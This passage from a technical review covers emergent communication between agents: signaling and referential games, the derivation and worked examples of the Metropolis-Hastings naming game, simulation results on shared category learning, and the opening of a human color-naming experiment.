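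Maximizing J amounts to maximizing the mutual information between observations and messages, which is the amount that a message reduces uncertainty about the observation:

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty before the message arrives and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty left afterward. The best possible receiver uses the true posterior, p(x | m), and its score is −H(X | M). Any other receiver scores lower, so in every case

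I(X; M) ≥ H(X) + J

The world fixes H(X), so when training raises J, it also raises the lower bound on the mutual information. The bound equals the mutual information when the receiver's probabilities match the true posterior.

Suppose the sender sees red, orange, blue and green equally often, so that H(X) is 2 bits. It has one word for red and orange and another for blue and green. A receiver that gives each of the two colors a word covers a probability of 0.5 scores log₂ 0.5 = −1, and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A receiver that always gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1 averages about −1.74. The minimum is then 2 − 1.74 = 0.26 bits, although the messages still carry 1 bit.

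A sender that used one word for red and blue and the other for orange and green would also convey exactly 1 bit. Rewarding the agents for being understood encourages them to use the same code, but not to choose categories that a person would recognize.

This is a practical problem in referential games, the deep-learning counterpart of Steels's guessing game. The receiver must pick the sender's target from several candidates, and both agents get a reward if it succeeds. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, started with networks that had learned English color words from about 12,400 rounds of a game in which one person named one of three colors so that a partner could find it. The networks then practiced with each other on new sets of three colors. Their success rate rose from 87% to 94%, but their words changed meaning in ways that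 no English speaker would expect.

Zhang and colleagues measured the change by convexity. They took the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the colors a word applies to, and calculated the fraction of it that the word covers. People's color words averaged 0.32. The networks started at 0.60, partly because they used only about 14 words, and broad categories are less likely to be fragmented. After practice with a single partner, they used about 32 words and their average had dropped to 0.24. A pair of networks can do well with a word that covers an irregular set of colors, because the listener has learned the same set and only has to rule out two other candidates.

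A speaker that practiced with 30 listeners in turn developed more regular color categories than one with a single listener, with a convexity of 0.31, close to the human value. But its words also drifted further from their English meanings, by an average of 49 compared with 40. Zhang and colleagues reduced the drift to 38 and raised convexity to 0.37 by also repeating human examples of the rarer color words in the first stage of training. They consider this combination the most human-like overall.

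### How much feedback learners need

The networks in that study practiced for about 370,000 scored rounds, far more than any child gets. The main objection to rewarded language games comes from research on child development, especially by the psychologist Michael Tomasello. As Loetzsch summarizes his account, speaking is a cooperative act in which one person draws another's attention to something, relying on what they both already know. Infants begin to follow looks and pointing around their first birthday, when they have few words or none, so they can often tell what an adult is talking about before they know the word for it. Adults seldom test them on the word or tell them whether they have matched it to the right thing.

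*Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005) makes a related criticism of the color simulations. Children learn color words slowly, while agents in the guessing game learn words fast. The paper recommends cross-situational learning, in which the learner tracks what is present each time it hears a word. A child who hears "red" used for an apple, a sock and a bus can work out what the three objects have in common without anyone correcting the child's guesses.

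Steels agrees that the Talking Heads are not a realistic model of how children learn language. But he and his colleagues argue that agents cannot create a vocabulary just by tracking statistics, because that gives them no reason to settle on the same efficient set of words. In their view, agents also have to find out which words succeed. The argument is more convincing for a group that starts with no language than for a child, who joins adults who already agree on their words. It may be wrong even for the group, since the Metropolis-Hastings naming game was designed to produce agreement without a reward.

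People can also get feedback from the outcome of a request, without a correction or a score. The person in Steels's dinner example who asks for the wine and gets the vinegar knows at once that something went wrong, as does a toddler who asks for milk and gets juice. Any task that two people do together can supply this signal, so a reward for success is less artificial than it looks in a training program. But the signal is rarer for children than in the games, because much of what they hear doesn't require them to do anything.

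Joint attention is a strong assumption too. A model without rewards usually has to assume that in every exchange both agents know which object a name refers to. The Talking Heads agents need this only after a failure, when the speaker points. Before that, they know only which part of the board to look at, and the hearer has to work out the rest from the word. Removing the reward therefore makes learning more like a child's in one respect, but also removes much of the difficulty of understanding a speaker. Children probably have to learn from some joint attention and some feedback, neither of which is perfectly reliable.

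### Messages as hidden variables

The mathematics of the two approaches is closer than the dispute over feedback suggests. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* calls Lewis-style games discriminative and contrasts them with naming games based on generative models. In 2024 Ryo Ueda and Taniguchi showed that a signaling game can be generative as well if its objective has one more term. As Taniguchi and colleagues explain, the agents then maximize

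J′ = E[ log R(x | m) − β KL( S(m | x) ‖ p(m) ) ]

The new element, p(m), is a prior over messages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the sender's choice of messages for a particular observation departs from that prior, and β sets the weight of this divergence.

Machine-learning researchers already used this objective to train variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a hidden code and reconstruct the data from it. In the language game, the sender compresses an observation into a message, which serves as the hidden code, and the receiver reconstructs the observation from it. When β is 1, the agents are fitting a generative model in which messages are the hidden causes of observations. Ueda has since given the referential game a similar form, in which the model treats the candidates as known.

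The extra term also encourages the sender to use familiar words. Part of it is −log p(m), the surprisal of the message, which psycholinguists use to measure how much effort a word takes to process. Suppose a common word has a prior probability of 1/2 (a surprisal of 1 bit) and a more precise word has 1/8 (3 bits). If the precise word raises the receiver's probability for the right answer from 1/2 to 1, it improves the first part of the objective by 1 bit but worsens the second part by 2β bits. A sender that always uses the same word for the same thing should choose the precise word if β is below 0.5 and the common one if it is above.

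The agents in this version still have unequal roles. Only the sender observes anything, and the receiver has to reconstruct the observation from the message. Taniguchi and colleagues point out that this arrangement is hard to extend to a large, decentralized group. In their naming games, both agents look at the object and either can propose a name, so the name they settle on has to fit both agents' observations.

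## How exchanging names can work as statistical inference

The Metropolis-Hastings naming game (MH naming game) lets two agents settle on a name that fits what both of them observe, even though neither can see the other's observations. A speaker proposes a name for an object, and a listener accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the name fits its own observations. With the right acceptance probability, the resulting names follow the distribution that Bayes' rule would give if applied to both agents' observations together.

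### One robot cut in half

The idea began as a way to organize the software of a single robot. In *SERKET*, Nakamura and colleagues split a large category model into modules that share a hidden variable and must settle on the same value for it. In one method they tested, a module sends another the probability of every possible category. In a second method, which they described but did not test, one module proposes a single category based on its own data and another accepts or rejects it. The receiving module can calculate the correct acceptance probability from its own part of the model.

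Hagiwara, Kobayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization*, used this method to model two agents talking. They started with a simple version of MLDA for a robot with touch and sight. They cut the model between the two senses, leaving the hidden category as the only link between the halves. Then they treated the halves as two agents and the category as a word. For one object, the joint model is

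p(w, z_A, z_B, o_A, o_B) = p(w) p(z_A | w) p(o_A | z_A) p(z_B | w) p(o_B | z_B)

As before, w is the sign, z is an agent's internal representation and o is its observation. The formula treats the word as a cause of what the agents have in mind, but only in the sense that the word is a prior, like the flatmate's call of "rice". The arrows can also point the other way, as in the model in *Symbol Emergence as Inter-personal Categorization with Head-to-head Latent Word* (2022), where the two agents' categories jointly determine the word.

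A program inside one robot could find w by Gibbs sampling. It would multiply p(z_A | w) by p(z_B | w) for every possible word, then draw a word with probability proportional to the product. Hagiwara and colleagues point out that two separate agents cannot do this because each has only one of the two factors. They need a method that doesn't require both factors in one place.

### The four steps of the game

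Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, generalized the game beyond Hagiwara's particular model. It has four steps:

1. Both agents observe the same object, and each infers its own internal representation.
2. The speaker draws a sign at random from its posterior, p(w | z_speaker), and says it. The listener accepts the sign with probability r and otherwise keeps the one it already had for that object.
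3. After the agents have gone through all the objects in this way, the listener updates its categories to fit the signs it now holds.
4. The agents swap roles and start again.

The acceptance probability is

r = min(1, p(z_listener | proposed sign) / p(z_listener | current sign))

Each of the two probabilities measures how well the listener's internal representation of the object fits the things it calls by that sign. Suppose the listener calls a stone "dodo" and the speaker calls it "bababa". If the stone looks at least as much like the listener's other bababas as like its dodos, the listener accepts the speaker's name. If "bababa" fits only half as well as "dodo", the listener accepts it half the time.

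The speaker never finds out what the listener decided, and its own stored sign for the object does not change. Neither agent gets a reward or a correction, but both have to be looking at the same object.

Researchers use two experimental controls that fix the value of r. In the all-acceptance control, r is always 1 and the listener takes every name, while in the no-communication control r is always 0. *Generative Emergent Communication*, by Taniguchi and colleagues, contains a misprint that puts the proposed sign in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for r. This would make r always 1, as in the all-acceptance control.

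### Why the listener needs only its own evidence

The rule for r comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a general method for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. The distribution of interest is the target, p. The algorithm holds a current value, draws a new one from an easier distribution, q, and moves to the new value with probability

min(1, [p(new) × q(current)] / [p(current) × q(new)])

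The p terms favor values that are more probable under the target. The q terms correct for the easier distribution proposing some values more often than others. After enough steps, the algorithm holds each value with a frequency that is about equal to its probability under the target.

In the naming game, the target is the posterior that uses both agents' internal representations:

p(w | z_speaker, z_listener) ∝ p(w) p(z_speaker | w) p(z_listener | w)

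The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The proposals come from the speaker's own posterior:

q(w) ∝ p(w) p(z_speaker | w)

Write w′ for the proposed sign, w for the listener's current one, and S and L for speaker and listener. The ratio in the algorithm is then

[p(w′) p(z_S | w′) p(z_L | w′) × p(w) p(z_S | w)] / [p(w) p(z_S | w) p(z_L | w) × p(w′) p(z_S | w′)]

Every term that involves the speaker appears once above the line and once below it, and so does the prior. After they cancel, the ratio is

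p(z_L | w′) / p(z_L | w)

The listener can compute this without knowing anything about the speaker. The speaker's evidence still counts, because it determines how often the speaker proposes each sign. If the listener also estimated what the speaker thought and included that in r, it would count the speaker's evidence twice.

The prior cancels only if both agents have the same one. If the speaker tends to use some sign more often than the listener expects, that tendency affects its proposals and r does not correct for it. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues avoid the problem by making all signs equally probable at the start.

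### A worked example

In a simple example, a speaker and a listener have two possible signs for one object. Both signs are equally likely under the prior, and neither agent's categories change. The speaker's internal representation has probability 0.6 given sign 1 and 0.2 given sign 2. The listener's has probability 0.2 given sign 1 and 0.5 given sign 2, so the speaker favors sign 1 and the listener favors sign 2.

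The speaker proposes sign 1 with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 and sign 2 with probability 0.25. A listener that holds sign 2 accepts sign 1 with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A listener that holds sign 1 always accepts sign 2, because it fits better. In one exchange, the listener therefore moves from sign 2 to sign 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and from sign 1 to sign 2 with probability 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

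Suppose 600 such listeners hold sign 1 and 500 hold sign 2. In the next round, about 600 × 0.25 = 150 switch from sign 1 to sign 2, and about 500 × 0.30 = 150 switch the other way. The totals stay the same, so the game settles at 6/11 for sign 1 and 5/11 for sign 2. Someone who had both agents' numbers would multiply them, getting 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for sign 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for sign 2. The pooled posterior for sign 1 is then 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.10), which is also 6/11.

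| | Sign 1 | Sign 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's evidence alone | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Listener's evidence alone | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Both agents' evidence pooled | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| MH naming game | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| All-acceptance | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Under all-acceptance, the listener copies the speaker's distribution and ignores its own evidence, so the result depends on who is speaking. If the agents swap roles, all-acceptance gives sign 1 a probability of 0.29, while the MH naming game still gives 6/11. In the MH naming game, the new speaker proposes sign 1 with probability 2/7, and the new listener always accepts it in place of sign 2. The new speaker proposes sign 2 with probability 5/7, and the new listener accepts it in place of sign 1 with probability 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. The odds of sign 1 against sign 2 are therefore 2/7 to 5/21, or 6 to 5, which gives sign 1 the same probability of 6/11. Taniguchi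 and colleagues accordingly say that turn-taking is natural in conversation but not mathematically required.

In this case, the game quickly approaches its final distribution. A listener that starts with sign 2 holds sign 1 with probability 0.30 after one exchange, 0.435 after two and 0.535 after five, compared with 0.545 in the long run.

Both agents have to behave randomly for this to work. If the speaker always said its favorite name, sign 1, the listener would eventually accept it and then never hear an alternative. If the listener accepted only names that fit at least as well as its current one, it would accept sign 2 the first time the speaker said it and never switch again. In either case, one agent's preference alone would decide the name, though the pooled evidence is almost even.

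### What the theorem guarantees

The example keeps each agent's internal representation and categories fixed. In the full game these change too, and Taniguchi and colleagues' main theorem covers them as well. It states that the MH naming game is a Metropolis-Hastings sampler of

p(w, z, θ, φ | o)

Here w, z and o stand for all the signs, internal representations and observations. The parameters θ describe how each agent's internal representations produce its observations, and φ describes what each agent expects of things with a given sign. In the first part of the proof, each agent draws its own z, θ and φ from their probabilities given everything else, which is Gibbs sampling, a special case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. In the second, the signs change by the acceptance rule, which the cancellation above justifies. Taniguchi and colleagues conclude that the game is decentralized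 Bayesian inference: the agents compute a shared posterior through local exchanges, without any agent seeing all the data.

The theorem covers two agents. A third agent would have evidence that neither the speaker's proposal nor the listener's decision reflects, so *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) uses nested exchanges for larger groups.

More recent work states the result more cautiously. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) claims it only for the listener's choice of word while the private states and categories stay fixed, and *Atom as an Agent* (2026) attaches a similar condition. The first paper adds that the result does not show that the full game, with learning, samples the pooled posterior, or that the two agents will end up with the same word.

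The stronger claim seems difficult to defend because the joint model has one sign per object, while the algorithm lets the two agents store different signs for the same object. Each agent then learns from its own stored signs. The Gibbs part of the proof requires both agents to learn from the same signs, which happens only when they already agree.

In the worked example, if the agents take turns and nothing else changes, each agent's stored sign follows the pooled posterior, but the two signs are independent of each other. They match with probability (6/11)² + (5/11)² = 61/121, or about 50%. So when the evidence is ambiguous, the agents can sample correctly and still agree only about as often as two coin tosses would.

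Learning can produce the agreement. When a listener accepts sign 1 for an object, it adjusts its category for sign 1 to include that object, which makes it more likely to accept and propose sign 1 for similar things later. Suppose this continues until each agent's likelihoods are 0.9 for sign 1 and 0.1 for sign 2. The pooled posterior for sign 1 is then 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99, and the stored signs match about 98% of the time. Word scores grow in a similar way in Steels's agents, but here the listener's own acceptance strengthens a word, without any report that the exchange succeeded.

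Hagiwara and colleagues say they prove that symbol emergence in their model is guaranteed to converge. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi and colleagues say that the divergence between the agents' collective belief and the true posterior never increases on average. This is correct for fixed categories. In the worked example, a listener that starts with sign 2 has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.14 bits from the pooled posterior, which drops to 0.18 bits after one exchange and 0.04 after two. But learning changes the likelihoods, and therefore the posterior that the game is approaching, and the argument for fixed categories does not cover that case.

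### Evidence that the agents have in common

The pooled posterior also relies on MLDA's independence assumption, applied here to two agents instead of two senses. The agents' internal representations are assumed to be independent given the sign. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa examine where this assumption comes from. Earlier papers give the agents a shared hidden variable, whereas theirs starts from the shared object. Because both agents look at the same object, what one perceives gives information about what the other perceives. If the world consists of distinct kinds of things, the kind can serve as the shared variable w, and a word can stand for that kind.

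However, an object's kind does not explain everything that two agents' perceptions of it have in common. A shampoo bottle shaped like a drink bottle will probably look like a drink bottle to both agents. Suppose each agent's evidence favors "drink" by 3 to 1. With an even prior, the model treats the two judgments as independent evidence and multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If the unusual shape is the only reason for both judgments, the second adds no evidence, and the probability should still be 0.75. The game would sample the model's posterior correctly, but that posterior would give "drink" too high a probability.

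Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa acknowledge that this is an approximation and give a formula for how much dependence the model leaves out. The approximation should matter little when members of a kind differ only slightly, but it could matter more for a broad category such as "container", where much of what the agents perceive depends on the particular object.

### Neural networks and limited time

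Exact sampling is possible in Hagiwara's original model, which uses counts and Dirichlet priors as multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation does, but not in the version that Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues built for raw images. Each agent in that version has a variational autoencoder that compresses an image into 12 numbers, which form the internal representation. A Gaussian mixture model describes each sign as a bell-shaped cluster of these representations.

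The two parts of an agent learn in turn. The autoencoder trains for 100 steps, with the clusters as its prior, and passes its representations to the Gaussian mixture. The mixture draws new clusters by Gibbs sampling and passes them back. The clusters and signs are random draws, as the theorem requires, but the autoencoder's weights are not. Gradient descent searches for one set of weights that works well, whereas a true sampler would draw from all the sets that are plausible given the data. The autoencoder also only approximates the posterior over z. Taniguchi and colleagues describe the procedure as approximate sampling, so experiments have to show how close it comes to a centralized calculation.

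Even an exact sampler may take too long to find good categories. Suppose an internal representation is a single number, and the listener's is 1 unit from the center of the cluster for its current sign and 2 units from the center for the proposed sign. If both clusters have a standard deviation of 1, then

r = exp(−2²/2) / exp(−1²/2) = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

With 12 numbers that all disagree to the same extent, r is exp(−18), or about 1 in 66 million. The listener will therefore almost never adopt a wrong name, but mistakes also become hard to undo. Two agents might begin by using one sign for both forks and spoons and another for a few badly photographed knives. To give spoons their own name, they may have to pass through a stage in which some spoons have a sign that fits them very poorly. The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, a correct sampler will hold each arrangement of signs in proportion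 to its posterior probability, but it sets no limit on how long that takes.

The agents also don't need to explore every assignment of signs to objects. With ten signs that are interchangeable at the start, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign them to the same ten groups of objects, all with the same posterior probability. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* says that the game is guaranteed to draw signs from the posterior given both agents' observations. Taken literally, that posterior gives each sign a probability of 1/10 for a stone when averaged over everything the agents might learn, because the observations can determine only which objects should share a name, not which sign to use. A sampler that ran long enough to visit all the assignments would keep changing the word for "stone". A stable vocabulary requires the game to reach one good assignment and stay there for as long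 as the agents need it.

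## What simulated agents learn by naming things

The theorem does not establish whether two agents that are still learning will reach a good set of names in a reasonable time, so researchers use simulations to find out. Four studies from 2019 to 2026 test two agents that exchange one-word names. All four compare the MH naming game with the no-communication and all-acceptance controls. Three also compare it with centralized inference, in which a single program has access to both agents' internal representations and picks one sign per object for the pair. This gives a standard for judging how much the agents lose by exchanging only names.

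### Common words for ten objects

In the first experiment, from 2019, Hagiwara and colleagues pointed two cameras at ten everyday objects, including a stapler, a bottle and a box of tissues. Each camera took ten pictures of each object from its own angle. The two agents had 15 possible words and played 300 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

By the end of the game, the agents usually used the same word for the same object, with an average kappa of 0.88. Without communication, kappa was 0.01. Under all-acceptance, kappa rose quickly at first but then stalled, ending at 0.57. In ten samples for the bottle, both agents in the game said "c" every time. Under all-acceptance, one agent mostly said "b", while the other's answers were split between "i" and "b". The game did not always produce one word per object. Both agents called the book "b" six times out of ten and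 "k" the other four, which was possible because they had five more words than objects.

The game had little effect on the agents' categories. Hagiwara and colleagues used the ARI to measure how well the two agents' categories matched. It was 0.92 with the game and 0.89 without communication, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both agents used visual features from the same neural network, already trained on labeled photographs, so they probably saw the objects in much the same way from the start. The experiment shows that the game can give two agents common words for categories they would have formed anyway. Testing whether words improve categories requires agents that have different information.

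### Agents with different senses

Hagiwara, Furukawa and colleagues (2021), in *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence*, ran such a test by taking senses away from one agent. They used recordings from a robot arm that looked at, shook and gripped 40 objects. Each agent got its own version of the data, with ten sets of recordings per object. The agents had 40 categories and 40 signs, so the task was in effect to recognize each object again. One agent always had sight, sound and touch. The other had the senses listed in the first column below. The scores are the ARI between this second agent's categories and the true ones, averaged over ten runs.

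| Senses of the second agent | No communication | MH naming game |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Sight | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Sound | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Sight and touch | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Sound and touch | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sight and sound | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Sight, sound and touch | 0.86 | 0.86 |

An agent with a single sense improved a great deal, and its partner's categories did not get worse. An agent with two senses clearly improved only when the missing sense was sound. Hagiwara and colleagues explain that sound plus either other sense was already enough to tell most of these objects apart. On artificial data in which each sense carried information that the other two lacked, an agent missing any one sense improved from 0.67 to about 0.72.

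The more accurate agent can also learn from the less accurate one. Working alone, an agent with sight and touch scored 0.73 at sorting objects, and an agent with only hearing scored 0.41. When they played the game with each other, their scores rose to 0.82 and 0.71. The second agent could hear differences between objects that the first had no way to detect.

This model keeps signs separate from private categories, so the researchers could score both against the true categories. When the second agent had only touch, the signs scored 0.75 and its private categories scored 0.49. The agent had learned to use different names for some objects that still felt alike to it.

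All of these scores come from objects that the agents had already named together. The program infers an agent's category for an object from both the agent's senses and the name it has stored, so part of the improvement comes from the name itself. The experiment does not show that an agent with only sight would sort a new object better once its partner had gone.

In another test, both agents had all three senses during the game. One then named an object, and the other had to predict from the name alone how the object would look, sound and feel. The predictions' similarity to what the first agent had sensed averaged 0.31 for sight, 0.63 for sound and 0.89 for touch, where 1 is a perfect match. For agents that had never communicated, the averages were 0.16, 0.38 and 0.31. Nakamura's robots similarly used a category to predict one sense from another, but here an agent used a word to predict what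 another agent had sensed.

### How names change what the vision network learns

The agents in these experiments had fixed features, so names could change how they grouped objects but not how they represented them. In a study first released in 2022, Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues removed this restriction by having each agent learn from raw images. One set of images had 10,000 handwritten digits, which the first agent saw upright and the second saw turned by 45 degrees. The other set had 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables, which the second agent saw turned by 25 degrees. The agents had ten signs and played 100 rounds, and the researchers ran each condition ten times.

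On the digits, both agents reached an ARI of 0.78 with the game, compared with 0.65 and 0.68 without communication. On the fruit, they reached 0.76 and 0.77, compared with 0.64 and 0.65. Kappa was above 0.9 in both cases. The 2019 model, which did not use a network to learn features from the pictures, scored 0.59 and 0.56 on the same fruit.

In the full version, an agent's categories also affect how its autoencoder learns to compress pictures. Suppose an agent stores the sign "3" for a picture of a lemon. Training penalizes the network for placing the picture far from the center of category 3. If one number represents the picture and the spreads involved are all 1, the penalty is half the squared distance. Moving the lemon from 3 units away to 1 unit away reduces the penalty from 4.5 to 0.5, and the network can do this as long as it can still reconstruct the picture. A name that came from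 the partner can therefore change which pictures the network places close together.

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters by rerunning every condition without it. The table gives the ARI of the first and second agents.

| Data | Neither names nor feedback | Feedback only | Names only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.78 |
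| Fruit | 0.53, 0.56 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.76, 0.77 |

Feedback helped even when the agents never communicated, because an agent's own categories can also improve its vision. On the fruit, names and feedback each added about 0.1, and together about 0.2. Their benefits seem to be additive, so there is no sign that names work mainly by retraining the network. Most of the benefit of names remained when they could not change the network.

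The partner's help is harder to explain, since the second agent's picture was the first agent's picture turned around and added almost no information. The partner probably helped because the two networks learned separately and made somewhat different mistakes, so combining their judgments canceled some of those mistakes. People often average several machine-learning models for the same reason. This is a smaller benefit than learning about a sound that an agent cannot hear.

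The agents could also generate a picture from a sign by decoding the center of its category. After the game, a sign produced the same digit in both agents, whereas without communication it produced different digits. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues concede that agents trained with rewards seem to do better on tests of this kind, but object that such agents rely on explicit feedback and on wrong answers to compare with the right one.

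### Agents that see from different positions

Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (November 2026) gave their agents different views. Their first experiment used an artificial world with objects in four clusters, centered on the corners of a tetrahedron. Each agent saw a flat projection of this world, like a shadow, with some noise added. Two clusters that overlap in one agent's projection can be well apart in the other's, so each agent may be able to distinguish objects that its partner confuses.

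There were 256 objects, and the largest cluster was about four times as common as the smallest. Each agent started with rough categories it had found in its own observations and gave them its own names in random order. The agents then had to improve these categories and work out which of their names corresponded. In 16 runs with different objects and viewing directions, the agents reached an average ARI of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.97 with the game, compared with 0.65 and 0.03 without communication.

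The second experiment used computer images of ten scanned fruits and vegetables, including a banana, a pumpkin and a piece of ginger. One camera was 15 degrees higher and 60 degrees further around the object than the other. Each agent trained its own vision network on 720 pictures, and the researchers then froze the networks, so names could change only the categories. The agents began with random names. The program shuffled the pictures every round, so the two agents saw the same object but not always from the same pair of angles. Over ten runs, the average ARI was 0.83 with the game and 0.55 without communication. The agents used the same word for two pictures of the same object 93% of the time, compared with 11% without communication.

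### What happens when agents accept every name

In these experiments, an agent that accepted every name usually didn't form better categories than one that never listened, even though it got more information from its partner. The table gives the ARI against the true categories, for each agent separately in the first three rows and averaged over both agents in the last two.

| Data | MH naming game | No communication | All-acceptance | Centralized inference |
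|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 objects, all senses | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.23, 0.25 | 0.87, 0.86 |
| Digits | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Fruit | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Four clusters | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Ten scanned objects | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

When the agents accepted every name, their categories were clearly worse than when they exchanged no names in three of the five cases, and about the same in the other two. The harm was greatest on the robot's recordings. When the second agent in that test had only sight, accepting every name reduced its ARI to 0.01 and its fully equipped partner's to 0.04.

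Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues point out that an agent that accepts every name also accepts names from a partner whose categories are still immature or wrong. On the digits, all-acceptance left some confusion between 4 and 9, which the game cleared up. On the fruit, all-acceptance left two signs that produced pictures of the same fruit and three others that produced blurred mixtures. This probably happens because a speaker's mistakes group things under one name that look quite different to the listener. The listener then has to widen its category to cover them, which makes its own names less reliable when it becomes the speaker. A listener that can refuse a name keeps many of these mistakes out of its categories.

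Agents that copied every name also agreed with each other less than agents that could refuse. On the fruit, kappa was 0.58 when agents accepted every name and 0.92 when they played the game. Copying can reduce agreement because the speaker draws a name at random from its posterior and doesn't store the name it says. If the speaker's categories are vague, that name will often differ from the one it has stored, and a listener that copies it will not match the speaker.

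However, accepting everything is not always harmful. On the artificial data of 2021, an agent with a single sense scored about 0.34 alone and about 0.45 under all-acceptance, which was about as good as its score with the game. Its partner was much better informed, so believing it was reasonable. But the same arrangement failed badly on the real recordings, and the studies do not establish why the results differed.

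Hagiwara and colleagues concluded in 2019 that communication requires the ability to reject what others say. The results support this for agents that learn in this way, but they do not show that the listener needs the exact Metropolis-Hastings rule. The two controls are extremes, and none of the four studies tested a rule in between. A listener might do nearly as well with a cruder rule, such as accepting any name that fits at least half as well as its current one.

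### Where centralized inference still does better

The game came close to centralized inference in every row of the table. On the digits, the centralized program was ahead by 0.03, about as much as the scores varied between runs. On the fruit, the game was slightly ahead. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues take the fruit result as support for their theorem, which implies that both methods sample from the same posterior. But similar accuracy is weak evidence for this, because two methods can make the same number of mistakes while assigning quite different probabilities to the alternatives.

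Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa found one statistically significant advantage for centralized inference. On the scanned objects, it used the same word for two pictures of the same object 98.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the game. Much of this advantage is built in because the centralized program writes the same word into both agents' memories, while agents in the game each store their own. The difference still matters for the purpose of the game, because two people who sort fruit equally well but use different words for one piece in fifteen will sometimes misunderstand each other.

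In the four-cluster world, the researchers also measured how well the agents' private states, taken together, fit the statistics of the world. The game scored −0.60 and a centralized sampling program scored −0.59, but a centralized program using variational inference did better with −0.70 (lower is better). Part of this gap may come from how the researchers calculated the scores. The variational program could spread its probability over several signs for an ambiguous object, while they evaluated the other two methods using only the last sign drawn.

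A program that was given the true positions and frequencies of the clusters did better still, with a fit of −0.92 and an ARI of 0.99. The game and the two centralized programs that learned the clusters all had an ARI of 0.91 or 0.92. Most of the remaining mistakes in this world therefore seem to come from learning with only 256 objects and imperfect assumptions about them, and limiting the agents to exchanging names reduces accuracy very little.

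### Limits that the experiments have in common

The worlds in these studies contain between 4 and 40 categories, and the researchers fixed the number of signs in advance. In every experiment except the 2019 one, that number matched the number of true categories. This helps the agents substantially, because deciding how many kinds there are is one of the hardest parts of sorting unfamiliar things. The 2019 agents had five spare words and used two of them for the book. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues suggest a prior that lets the number of signs grow, much like the one Nakamura's robots used for categories.

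The scores also describe how the agents sort the objects they learned from. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa set aside 360 pairs of pictures but did not use them for the reported results, and even those pictures showed the same ten scanned objects from other angles. A word such as "pear" is useful mainly because it applies to pears that nobody has seen before. A simple test would be to let two agents name one set of pears and apples, then separate the agents and see whether each sorts a new set better than an agent that learned alone. Araki's robot faced new objects in 2012, but it had learned its words from a person.

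In some of the experiments, the two agents' observations are also more alike than two people's would be. The rotated pictures are copies of the originals, and the 2021 agents heard the same recordings with different noise added. A badly written 4 looks like a 9 from either angle, so the model counts the same evidence twice.

Joint attention never fails in these simulations, because the program always presents both agents with the same object. Agents in the MH naming game may tolerate unreliable pointing better than Steels's agents did, since a listener will usually reject a name meant for a different object. But they may also be more fragile, because they get no later signal to reveal the mistake. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa list the reliability of joint attention among the things to vary in future experiments.

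Finally, the agents do not act on the world while they exchange names. Even in the 2021 study, the robot had finished shaking and gripping the objects before the exchange began. No agent chooses what to examine or asks for anything, and a wrong name has no consequences, so nothing determines which distinctions need their own words. The agents name whatever differences stand out in their data, while people in a kitchen may need separate words for two similar bottles because one holds wine and the other vinegar. Giving the agents tasks would address this, but would also bring back some of the feedback from success and failure that the game was designed to do without.

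## Whether people accept words as the model predicts

Simulated agents follow the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule because they are programmed to. If the rule also explains human language, people should accept and reject words in roughly the same way without being told to. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ten pairs of people.

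### Ten pairs of people naming colors

The members of each pair sat in separate rooms and saw the same 15 colored circles on their laptops. Each person first sorted the circles into categories labeled A to E. They then took turns naming a circle with one of these letters, and the other person pressed a button to accept or reject the name. Listeners could re-sort their circles after each decision, but nobody told them whether they were right. Each person made 45 decisions about a hard set of circles, with colors from three neighboring clusters, and 45 about an easy set, with clusters further apart.

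The game's formula for the acceptance probability, r, requires the listener's internal representation. The researchers could not observe this, so they used the category in which the listener had put the circle. A program used each person's own sorting and names to estimate how often circles with a given name belonged to each category. To predict whether a listener would accept a new name for a circle, the program put the estimates for that circle's category into the formula.

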